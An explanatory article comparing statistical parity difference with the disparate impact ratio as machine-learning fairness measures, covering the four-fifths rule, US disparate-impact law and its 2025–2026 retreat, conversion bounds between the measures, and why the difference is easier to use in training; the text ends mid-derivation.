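# Statistical parity difference as a training objective, and why it often replaces the disparate impact ratio

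## Two ways to compare selection rates

Statistical parity difference measures group fairness in machine learning as the gap between the rates at which a model gives two groups of people a favourable outcome, such as a job or a loan. The disparate impact ratio divides one rate by the other instead of subtracting. The ratio has the longer history in law and underlies the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that United States agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. But researchers who train models to treat groups more equally often use the difference in the training procedure, even when someone will later judge the model by the ratio.

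### Selection rates and base rates

These models are classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions. A classifier takes a description of a person, such as a job application, and usually computes a score for how likely the person is to do well. It then selects everyone who scores above a threshold and rejects everyone below it. Whether "yes" is the favourable output depends on the use. For example, a borrower wants a "no" from a model that predicts loan default, so an analyst has to recode that model's output before comparing groups.

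A comparison needs a protected group, whose treatment the analyst is checking, and a reference group to set beside it. The share of a group that gets the favourable outcome is its selection rate. Write p0 for the selection rate of the protected group and p1 for that of the reference group. If Ŷ stands for the decision (1 for selected, 0 for rejected) and A for the group (0 for protected, 1 for reference), then

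p0 = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) and p1 = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true or recorded label is positive, for example the share who would do the job well. The definition includes recorded labels because data sets rarely contain the true ones. A file of past promotions, for instance, records what managers decided, and the managers may have been unfair.

The group with the lowest base rate, the share of people with a positive label, can have the highest selection rate. *Common fairness metrics*, a page in the user guide for the open-source Python library Fairlearn, gives an example with toy data on eighteen people in three groups. In group a, which has the lowest base rate, two of the four people have a positive label, but the model selects three. In group b, five of the six have a positive label, and the model also selects three. A measure built on selection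 rates uses no labels, so it cannot show whether the model picked the right people within a group. This is convenient for employers, who have records of their hiring decisions long before they know how the new staff turned out. But because the measure ignores labels, it can conflict with equalized odds, which requires true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups.

### The difference and the ratio

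The statistical parity difference ("the difference" for short) is

D = p0 − p1,

and the disparate impact ratio ("the ratio") is

R = p0 / p1.

The difference ranges from −1 to 1, while the ratio ranges from 0 upwards without limit and is undefined when the model selects nobody from the reference group. A negative difference and a ratio below one both mean that the protected group has the lower selection rate.

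Statistical parity, often called demographic parity, means that the two selection rates are equal. Equivalently, the decision is statistically independent of group membership, so knowing a person's group gives no information about whether the model selected them. Unless the model selects nobody, the difference between the rates is zero exactly when their ratio is one. The choice between the two measures therefore matters only for models that fall short of exact parity, as nearly all do in practice.

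Both formulas depend on which group comes first. Swapping the groups flips the sign of the difference and turns the ratio into its reciprocal. Analysts who care only about the size of a disparity use symmetric forms, which are the absolute difference and the smaller rate divided by the larger. This ratio never exceeds one. Fairlearn's functions return the symmetric forms and handle any number of groups by comparing the highest and lowest selection rates. In the toy data those rates are 0.75 and 0.5, which gives a difference of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.67. The symmetric forms don't show the direction of the disparity, so a model that disadvantages the protected group can get the same figure as one that disadvantages the reference group.

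The sign convention also varies between software packages. IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric* (2025), a page of documentation for the company's model-evaluation software, describes a positive value as an advantage for the reference group, the reverse of the convention above. The page also gives the metric's range as 0 to 1, which is inconsistent with its explanation of values below 0. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking the order of subtraction.

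Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants in each group and uses a model to decide whom to hire. The model selects 200 applicants from the reference group and 150 from the protected group, so p1 is 0.20 and p0 is 0.15.

| Measure | Value at parity | Hiring example | Same example, groups swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, p0 − p1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Absolute difference | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
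| Ratio, p0 / p1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Smaller rate over larger | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The ratio of the selection rates is 0.75, and under the four-fifths rule a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The employer would need ten more hires from the protected group, 160 in all, to reach 0.8. Chance is an unlikely explanation with this many applicants, since the gap is about 2.9 standard errors wide. The gap seems small as a difference, at five percentage points, but larger as a ratio because selection is rare here and 0.05 is a quarter of 0.20. In general the ratio equals 1 + D/p1, which here is 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75.

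The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. The same employer rejects 850 applicants from the protected group and 800 from the reference group. The ratio of rejection rates is 1.06, which looks close to equal, although the same decisions gave a ratio of 0.75 for selection rates. The difference in rejection rates is 0.05, the same size as the difference in selection rates but with the opposite sign. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported ratio compares selections or rejections to interpret it.

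There is no settled threshold for an acceptable difference. Neither Fairlearn's page nor IBM's recommends a range, though IBM's gives zero as the best possible score. The range of −0.1 to 0.1 that many papers quote appears to come from the online demonstration of AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit that IBM released in 2018. The demonstration labelled differences in that range as fair, along with ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. In the hiring example, the difference falls within the fair range but the ratio does not. US employment guidelines set no threshold for the difference.

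### Where the measures and their names came from

Computer scientists first compared rates by dividing one by another. In *Discrimination-aware Data Mining* (2008), Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini searched records of past decisions for rules of the form "people in this group, in this situation, get refused credit". For each rule, they divided the group's refusal rate by the rate for everyone in the same situation, and called the result extended lift. A rule counted as discriminatory if its extended lift reached a limit chosen by the analyst. Extended lift is similar to the disparate impact ratio, but it uses refusals instead of selections and compares a group with the whole pool instead of with another group.

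The difference came into use through work on training classifiers. In *Three Naive Bayes Approaches for Discrimination-free Classification* (2010), Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer needed a number they could push towards zero while adjusting a simple probabilistic classifier. They subtracted one group's selection rate from the other's and called the result the discrimination score. Later authors often call it the Calders–Verwer score, and usually subtract the less favoured group's rate from the favoured group's.

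Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave "statistical parity" its standard meaning in computer science in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012): the people who get a given decision have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. They also defined an approximate version, in which the outcome distributions of two groups may differ by at most a small amount in total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no decision, this distance is the absolute difference between the groups' selection rates. The paper is better known for its objections to parity than for the definition.

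*Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), by Michael Feldman and colleagues, introduced the ratio in its legal form by turning the four-fifths rule from employment practice into a definition. Under this definition, a data set has disparate impact if the protected group's rate divided by the reference group's rate is 0.8 or less. After that paper, "disparate impact" could mean either the body of law or the ratio.

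Fairlearn's page lists "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity, along with "independence", "group fairness" and "statistical parity". Lawyers use the phrase for a kind of unlawful discrimination, but here it means exactly equal selection rates. According to the same page, the library's developers try to avoid legal terms in their documentation because users might confuse fairness with legality. Using "disparate impact" only for the legal doctrine and "disparate impact ratio" for the quotient avoids most of the confusion.

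### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law on job discrimination, issued the rule jointly with the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice in August 1978. The EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* contains the rule and covers tests and any other procedure that an employer uses to hire or promote. The agencies will generally regard a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, and generally will not if it is more than four-fifths.

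The four-fifths rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, not with that of a reference group fixed in advance, so it uses the smaller-over-larger form of the ratio. The word "generally" allows exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if it is based on small numbers.

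The agencies explained the rule the next year in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers to Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). They described four-fifths as a practical way to keep enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies and said it was not a legal definition. In one of their examples, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the highest rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the ratio for American Indian applicants indicates adverse impact. The hiring example above has the same 0.75 ratio, but the difference here, 15 percentage points, is three times as large.

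In another of their examples, an employer hires three of twenty men and one of ten women. The selection rates are 15% and 10%, a ratio of 0.67, but four hires are too few to support a finding. If the employer had hired a second woman instead of one of the men, the women's rate would have been twice the men's.

The result also depends on the stage of selection being measured. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with about 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates, a ratio of about 1.7. The Supreme Court held that the favourable final figure did not excuse the test. So if a model only screens applications before a human interview, balanced hiring may not settle a complaint about the screening.

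Machine-learning papers commonly treat 0.8 as a general pass mark for fairness. Fairlearn's developers strongly object, arguing that the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law and that passing it can give a company an unjustified sense of legal safety. The objection is sound as far as the law goes, but using 0.8 as a benchmark at least lets different research groups compare results, which is a weaker claim than most papers make for it.

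### Why the legal doctrine is more than a ratio

The guidelines gave a numerical test for a doctrine that the Supreme Court had already recognised. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to the job, and both excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". This became known as disparate-impact liability, and Congress added it to the statute in 1991.

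A low ratio is only the start of such a case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which opposes the broad version of the doctrine, sets out the steps in the statute. The claimant must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The Supreme Court decided in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) that a gap in the make-up of the workforce is not enough. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

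So the employer in the hiring example may be acting lawfully with a ratio of 0.75, if the model predicts performance and no equally good alternative would narrow the gap. Another employer might lose the case with a ratio of 0.82, if the applicant pool is large and the test is unrelated to the work. Fairness-aware training could matter most at the step about alternatives, because a model retrained to the same accuracy with a smaller gap is a natural candidate for the alternative that the employer should have adopted.

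Correcting a low ratio carries its own legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was racial discrimination, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that it would have lost the suit. The 1991 Act also bars employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. Employers therefore can't use a separate threshold for each group, which would be the simplest way to repair a hiring model.

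### The rule's standing in December 2026

Federal agencies have been retreating from disparate-impact doctrine since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directed the EEOC and other agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In a press release, the Justice Department quoted a passage criticizing a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups.

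The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law, went further on 9 June 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they envisage liability for unequal effects regardless of likely intent. It reasoned that employers facing such liability will start making decisions by race to avoid it. The office therefore read each step of the legal test narrowly. Business necessity would require only a rational connection to a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed job-related. The claimant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. Claimants could still use statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

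Within the regulations, the opinion specifically targets affirmative action and the validation studies that employers must run when a procedure has an adverse impact. It does not challenge the 0.8 threshold. But a ratio below 0.8 matters in practice mostly because of the duty to validate, so on the office's reading the threshold would have very little practical effect. The opinion also treats a neutral-looking action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. An employer who trains a hiring model to shrink a racial gap would seem to fit that description, though the opinion does not discuss machine learning and does not bind the courts. It also does not change the statute, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and state-law claims survive.

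Over the following months, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring rules. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer markets, said it would no longer bring disparate-impact cases, saying they exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC sent its proposed rescission of the guidelines to the White House for review in October. The EEOC's agenda, as summarised by the National Law Review, projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and other agencies could continue using the guidelines. As of early December, the guidelines appear to still be in place.

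If the guidelines are rescinded, courts can still use the four-fifths comparison as one piece of statistical evidence among others, because the guidelines are the agencies' reading of the statute. The EEOC acknowledges in its regulatory plan that its power to make legislative rules under Title VII covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case brought by a parents' group, the Association for Education Fairness, over admissions to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The parents say that a policy neutral on its face was designed to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. Balingit (2026) reported in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented among those admitted relative to their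 share of applicants. That is a comparison of selection rates, since a group's share of the places exceeds its share of the applicants exactly when its selection rate exceeds the overall rate. The justices will consider whether a group in this position must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The case is not about Title VII, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect how disparate impact doctrine works in employment.

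State and local rules continue to apply whatever the federal agencies do. California's employment regulations have long adopted the 1978 guidelines by reference. Amendments that took effect in October 2025 extend the state's ban on practices with an unjustified adverse impact to automated decision systems. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The city doesn't set a minimum ratio, but the employer or employment agency that uses the tool must publish a summary of the results on its website.

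## What a small difference says about the ratio

The four-fifths rule and New York City's impact ratio both divide by the highest group's selection rate. Anyone who knows that rate can calculate the disparate impact ratio from the statistical parity difference, or the difference from the ratio. Without that rate, one can conclude very little about the ratio from a small difference, because the ratio could be anywhere from zero to nearly one.

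### Converting between the measures

Write H for the higher of the two selection rates and L for the lower, whichever groups they belong to. The absolute difference is |D| = H − L and the symmetric ratio is L/H, so

1 − L/H = (H − L)/H = |D|/H.

One minus the ratio equals the absolute difference in selection rates divided by the larger rate. In the hiring example, this equals a quarter.

In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) proved this identity for any rate between 0 and 1, so it also covers error rates and accuracy. They considered only two groups, but with more groups the identity still holds for the highest and lowest rates, because that pair gives both the largest difference and the smallest ratio.

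*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a training method for fairness across overlapping groups. The method uses the same statistical test and training objective for both measures because they agree at exact parity. When a model misses parity, the method can report the gap as the logarithm of the ratio, log p0 − log p1, which is itself a difference and only changes sign when the groups are swapped.

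Away from parity, the conversion between the difference and the ratio depends on H. A ratio of at least 0.8 means that |D|/H is at most 0.2, so a model meets the four-fifths rule exactly when |D| ≤ 0.2H. The table shows how this limit shrinks as H falls. The last column gives the lowest ratio a model can have when its difference is at most 0.1.

| Larger selection rate | Largest difference that meets the four-fifths rule | Lowest ratio possible with a difference of 0.1 or less |
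|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 0 |

A tolerance of 0.1 is still common. The documentation for Holistic AI's fairness library lists −0.1 to 0.1 as the fair range for the difference and 0.8 to 1.2 for the ratio. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) treats a difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable by research convention. The 0.1 and 0.8 limits coincide only when the larger rate is 50%. Above that, the difference limit is stricter. For example, rates of 90% and 75% pass the ratio limit at 0.83 but fail the difference limit at 0.15.

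When both selection rates are 10% or lower, a tolerance of 0.1 on their difference rules out nothing, because the gap between two rates can't exceed the larger one. A model could select 10% of the reference group and nobody from the protected group and still meet the tolerance. Many hiring models have selection rates this low.

### Bounds when the rates are roughly known

An analyst who has the difference but not the exact rates can still bound the ratio. Suppose both rates lie between a and b, and they differ by d. The ratio is 1 − d/H, which rises with H. The larger rate is at least a + d, because the smaller one is at least a, and it is at most b. Therefore

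a/(a + d) ≤ L/H ≤ 1 − d/b.

If both rates lie between 0.4 and 0.7 and the difference is 0.1, the ratio is between 0.80 and 0.86. That range is narrow enough to treat the two measures as interchangeable for many purposes. With no information about the rates (a = 0 and b = 1), the ratio can be anything from 0 to 1 − d.

A given difference allows a much wider range of ratios when the rates can be close to zero. If both rates lie between 0.55 and 0.95, a difference of 0.1 puts the ratio between 0.85 and 0.89. If they lie between 0.01 and 0.41, a range of the same width, that difference allows any ratio from 0.09 to 0.76.

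For narrow ranges, Yeh and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio by the midpoint of the two bounds. The largest possible error is (√b − √a)²/(2b), or about 0.03 for the range 0.4 to 0.7. Because of an algebra error in the last step of their proof, they give a much larger maximum, half of 1 − a/b. For the same range that is 0.21, which would be too large for the estimate to be of much use.

Employers often know before training a model what share of all applicants they intend to select. This overall rate is a weighted average of the groups' selection rates, so the larger group rate can't be below it. Keeping the difference within 0.2 times the overall rate therefore guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8. In the hiring example, the employer selects 350 of 2,000 applicants, or 17.5%, so a tolerance of 0.035 is enough to guarantee that ratio. If the larger group rate is 20%, the exact limit is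 0.04.

It is easier to bound the difference using the ratio. If the ratio falls short of one by at most T, then |D| ≤ T × H, and since H is at most one, the difference is also at most T. A model that meets a tolerance of T on the ratio therefore meets the same tolerance, or any looser one, on the difference. Yeh and colleagues write that it meets any tolerance T′ ≤ T, which appears to have the inequality reversed. For example, rates of 90% and 72% give a ratio of 0.8, so T is 0.2, but the difference is 0.18 and fails a tolerance of 0.1. They are still right that limiting the ratio also limits the difference, but that the ratio may remain unconstrained when only the difference is limited.

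### Counting rejections instead of selections

The identity explains why counting rejections changed the ratio so much in the hiring example. Rejection rates are 1 − H and 1 − L, so |D| stays the same, but its divisor changes from H to 1 − L.

The effect is greatest when nearly everyone gets the same decision. If a model accepts 98% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.99, but the ratio of rejection rates, 1% to 2%, is 0.5. The difference is 0.01 for both acceptance and rejection. In general, the ratio of acceptance rates shows the larger disparity when the two acceptance rates average less than 50%, and the ratio of rejection rates shows the larger disparity when they average more.

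This asymmetry was at issue in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals case in the First Circuit in which ten Black plaintiffs challenged the Boston police's use of a hair test for cocaine. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive, compared with 30 of 10,885 on white officers and cadets. The failure rates were 1.3% and just under 0.3%, so Black officers and cadets failed nearly five times as often. Their passing rate was still 99% of the white officers and cadets' rate, and the two passing rates differed by one percentage point.

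The trial judge had ruled for the department. According to Califano and Kappelman (2012), he rejected the plaintiffs' failure rates, reasoning that the four-fifths rule concerns selection and not exclusion. The appeals court reversed him on this part of the case and held that a statistically significant gap is enough to start a claim, whatever its size.

The First Circuit illustrated the problem with a hypothetical department that fires 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers. Because 82% of Black officers and 100% of white officers keep their jobs, the department passes the four-fifths rule. If the court compared firing rates instead, the department would fail, but so would one that fired a single Black officer and nobody else. A department that gave raises to 1% of white officers and 0.6% of Black officers would also fail, although far fewer people would lose out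 than in the mass firing, and they would lose less. The difference ranks these cases more sensibly, at 0.18 for the mass firing, 0.004 for the raises and 0.002 for the single firing.

Recent tests of AI models show the same effect. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed 1,505 photographs of faces to eight models that can interpret images, asked questions about them, and counted how often each model gave an adverse answer, such as judging someone sick or unqualified. The table uses four of their comparisons. Each ratio is the smaller published rate divided by the larger, calculated for this report.

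| Model and topic | Adverse answers | Difference | Ratio of adverse rates | Ratio of non-adverse rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, healthcare | 0.1% (Asian), 0.9% (Black) | 0.008 | 0.11 | 0.992 |
| Qwen3-VL, hiring | 0.3% (women), 1.4% (men) | 0.011 | 0.21 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring | 0.8% (women), 3.5% (men) | 0.027 | 0.23 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, healthcare | 46.2% (women), 58.0% (men) | 0.118 | 0.80 | 0.781 |

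InternVL3 looks worst by the ratio of adverse rates and best by the ratio of non-adverse rates, while the reverse is true for Llama 3.2 Vision. The statistical parity difference gives the same ranking whether the analyst counts adverse or non-adverse answers, and here it matches the ranking by the ratio of non-adverse rates.

InternVL3's ninefold disparity is also fragile. The benchmark has 171 photographs of Asian people and six healthcare questions with an adverse option, so a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about one answer. Khazaie and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no significance tests. They report gaps and ratios together because neither determines the other.

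### Experiments on sampled and trained models

The bounds show which combinations of difference and ratio are possible, but not which occur in practice. Yeh and colleagues investigated this with two data sets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, including whether they reoffended within two years, and LIAR contains political statements labelled as true or false. The researchers compared false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy between Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and between Democratic and Republican speakers in LIAR. They did not test selection rates, so their results are relevant to statistical parity only because the arithmetic is the same.

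The first experiment used 1.5 million untrained logistic regression models, which score each case by a weighted sum of its features, with randomly drawn parameters. Accuracy ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 on both data sets, and the relationship between the difference and the ratio was nearly linear, as the bounds predict when values stay well away from zero. Error rates ranged from 0 to 1, and models with the same difference in error rates could have very different ratios.

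The researchers then removed race or party from the inputs, along with features that act as proxies for them. This made large differences in error rates much harder to reach, since a model could no longer base its decision on group membership alone. But the ratios still covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Yeh and colleagues concluded that models may satisfy a limit on the difference without any fairness training, which would make the limit nearly meaningless. This worry is reasonable, but models with random parameters are weak evidence of how often trained models would satisfy the limit.

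The next experiment used logistic models trained with a fairness penalty, which adds a measure of unfairness to the usual loss with an adjustable weight. One version penalized the absolute difference, and the other penalized how far the ratio fell below one. With 100 weights and 100 random starts for each, the results of the two versions lay nearly on the same line.

The identity may explain this, because the shortfall is the difference divided by the larger rate. Penalizing the ratio is therefore like penalizing the difference with a weight that varies with the larger rate. If that rate stays fairly steady during training, adjusting the weight makes up for the choice of measure. This is the best experimental support for replacing the ratio with the difference in a penalty, though Yeh and colleagues note that they have not proved when the alignment will occur.

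The results diverged under hard constraints, which are limits that the trained model must meet. These runs used the Seldonian Toolkit, software that searches for a model that satisfies a limit with high confidence. They covered six tolerances from 0.025 to 0.2, with 1,000 runs for each. On COMPAS, when the limit applied to false negative rates, the models with a limit on the ratio lay on a straight line, while the models with a limit on the difference had widely varying ratios. For false positive rates, the models with a limit on the ratio had ratios closer to one than models with a limit on the difference did at the same difference.

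Yeh and colleagues attribute the divergence to how the toolkit estimates each measure. The toolkit uses the expected value of the ratio, which generally does not equal the expected difference divided by the expected larger rate. Another likely reason is that they used the same six tolerances for both measures. When the larger rate is 0.3, a tolerance of 0.1 on the ratio equals one of 0.03 on the difference, so the ratio constraint was stricter. A fairer comparison would scale the tolerance on the difference by the larger rate, and might show that much of the ratio's advantage comes from the tighter limit.

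### Choosing a scale

Habit seems to explain some of the difference's popularity. Yeh and colleagues asked five research teams why they had chosen the measure they used in training, in papers at the 2021 and 2022 conferences on fairness, accountability and transparency. All five had used the difference, and all said they did so because earlier papers had. Five teams are too few to show that the field as a whole had no better reason.

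Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless there is a reason to prefer the difference in a particular application, such as a law that refers to the difference or the difference being easier to optimize as a constraint. Their argument is strongest for error rates, because training pushes them towards zero, where a small difference limits the ratio least. Selection rates need not fall during training, so for them the argument depends on how low the rates are. It applies well to a hiring model that selects 3% of applicants, but is weaker for a lender that approves 60%.

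*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of fair learning, makes the fullest recent case for the ratio. Than argues that a gap of 0.01 is trivial between rates of 51% and 50%, but between 2% and 1% it means that one group faces twice the risk. The difference can also shrink while relative inequality grows. Suppose an employer raises its threshold and the selection rates fall from 20% and 15% to 4% and 2%. The difference improves from 0.05 to 0.02, but the ratio worsens from 0.75 to 0.50. A model trained only to reduce the difference could therefore improve its score by selecting fewer people.

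Than also argues that a ratio means the same thing at any scale, since 1.5 always represents 50% more risk. That is true only after the analyst has chosen which outcome to count. The choice is easy for harms such as errors, the main subject of Than's paper. It is less obvious for selection, since a rejected applicant could reasonably care about either the selection rate or the rejection rate. In employment, the convention is to compare selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does.

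The case for the difference starts with the number of people affected, which is the gap multiplied by the size of the disadvantaged group. This is how many more of its members would have been selected at the other group's rate. In the hiring example, it is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 people. An employer with selection rates of 2% and 1.5% has the same ratio of 0.75, but the gap affects only five people in a group of 1,000. A regulator deciding which employer to investigate first would usually give more weight to 50 lost jobs than to five. The ratio is more relevant to an applicant who wants to know whether the process at either employer gives them an equal chance.

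Ratios are also unstable at low rates. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which estimates fairness when no single data set has all the necessary information, warns that small shifts in the rates can change the ratio greatly. Its experiments discard scenarios with a ratio above 5 because such values may come from infeasible distributions. This cut-off is one-sided, so a ratio of 0.15 would pass, although swapping the groups turns the same disparity into a ratio of about 6.7.

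Than accepts that a ratio becomes uninformative when both rates are negligible, and so divides by the larger of the rate and a fixed floor. A similar floor would work for selection rates, replacing |D|/H with |D|/max(H, c). With c at 5% and a limit of 0.2, this is the four-fifths rule whenever the larger rate is above 5%. Below that, it limits the difference to 0.01. But someone has to choose the floor, and a high one would allow serious disparities in very selective decisions.

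An improving ratio can also mislead. Narla adjusted the decision thresholds for each group in a trained model that predicts which Lending Club borrowers will default. Before the adjustment, the model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile 2.78 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the share of borrowers flagged had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every quartile, twice the actual default rate, and the difference between the lowest and highest quartiles had fallen only from 0.024 to 0.018. Narla points out that the method also optimized for a different kind of accuracy, so the parity constraint may not have caused the whole increase.

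In Narla's agricultural loan data, the ratio moved from 0.65 to 1.04 while the difference more than tripled, from 0.009 to 0.031. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the ratio compares partnerships with corporations, while the difference compares the highest and lowest rates among all types of business.

Readers who have both measures for the same two groups can calculate the selection rates, since H = |D|/(1 − L/H). Narla's law-school data compares two racial groups on predictions of who will pass the bar exam. The adjustment cut the difference from 0.351 to 0.030 and raised the ratio from 0.643 to 0.957. The formula implies that the majority group's predicted pass rate fell from about 98% to about 70%, while the minority group's rose only from about 63% to 67%. As with the loans, the change in the accuracy target may account for part of that fall.

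## Why the difference is easier to train on

The research teams that Yeh and colleagues asked had chosen the difference out of habit, but other researchers have given technical reasons against training on the ratio. Some of those reasons apply equally to the difference. Most of the others apply when the ratio is a penalty in the loss, but not when it only has to meet a fixed limit, such as the four-fifths rule's 0.8.

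### Flat regions and non-convexity

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, set out to train models that meet the four-fifths rule. They used logistic regression and support vector machines, which both draw a boundary through the data and select everyone on one side. One of their two reasons for not using the rule itself in training was that the ratio is a non-convex function of the model's parameters. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. On a non-convex function, the same algorithm can get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest.

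Zafar and colleagues' other reason was that the ratio stays the same when the boundary moves without anyone crossing it. Most training algorithms rely on the gradient, which measures how much a function changes with each parameter. Where the ratio doesn't change, the gradient is zero, so the algorithm has no direction to move in. They call these places saddle points, though "flat regions" would be more accurate. They trained instead on the covariance between people's group and their distance from the boundary. That distance is one of several stand-ins for the yes-or-no decision.

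Both reasons are correct, but neither is a reason to prefer the difference to the ratio. On a training set, a selection rate is a count divided by a group's size, so it changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold. Any measure calculated from two selection rates is therefore constant between crossings. Suppose two applicants from the protected group score 1 and 4, and two from the reference group score 2 and 3. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold.

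| Threshold | p0 | p1 | Absolute difference | Smaller rate over larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Above 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Both measures are constant within each row and jump between rows, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere. The difference is also non-convex, since it is zero in three separate places and 0.5 in between. The ratio has the extra problem of being undefined when the model selects nobody. Fairlearn's guide to metrics warns that the selection rate is coarse and therefore tricky to use as an optimization constraint, and this warning applies to both measures.

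The non-convexity comes from parity itself. *On the nonconvexity of some push-forward constraints* (De Lara, Deronzier and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that if a non-negative convex function equals zero for two models, it also equals zero for every weighted average of them. A convex measure of unfairness is therefore possible only if averaging two fair models always gives another fair model.

If a model is considered fair when its scores have the same distribution in both groups, averaging two fair models often produces an unfair one. Suppose applicants take two tests, and results on each test have the same distribution in both groups. Each applicant's two results are identical in the reference group but unrelated in the protected group. Scoring people by the first test is fair, and so is scoring them by the negative of the second. But the average of these two scores is zero for everyone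 in the reference group and varies within the protected group.

De Lara and colleagues began this work after failing to find a convex penalty for statistical parity. The absolute difference and the symmetric ratio's shortfall from one are both zero exactly at parity, so replacing one with the other can't avoid the problem.

### Selecting people with a probability

The two measures behave differently if the model can randomise. A randomised classifier selects each person with probability f(x), so a group's expected selection rate is the average of f(x) over its members. If an employer applies one classifier to a random half of the applicants and another to the rest, each group's expected selection rate is the average of its rates under the two classifiers. This is because selection rates are linear in the classifier. The difference between two groups' rates is therefore also linear, and its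 absolute value is convex, but their ratio is generally neither linear nor convex.

For example, suppose one classifier selects 10% of both groups, and another selects 30% of the protected group and 60% of the reference group. An even mixture of the two selects 20% and 35%. The difference is 0 for the first classifier, −0.30 for the second and −0.15 for the mixture, which is halfway between them. The ratios are 1, 0.50 and 0.57, so the mixture's shortfall from one is 0.43, while the average for its two components is only 0.25. A convex measure of unfairness is never worse for a mixture than the average of its components, so the ratio's shortfall is not convex.

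This is compatible with De Lara and colleagues' non-convexity result, because they compare the whole distribution of a model's scores, while only the average matters here. They saw no natural way to make parity convex by randomising, but for yes-or-no decisions, giving each person a probability of selection is enough.

Under a hard constraint, the ratio is just as convenient as the difference. Multiplying both sides by p1 turns p0/p1 ≥ t into

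p0 − t p1 ≥ 0,

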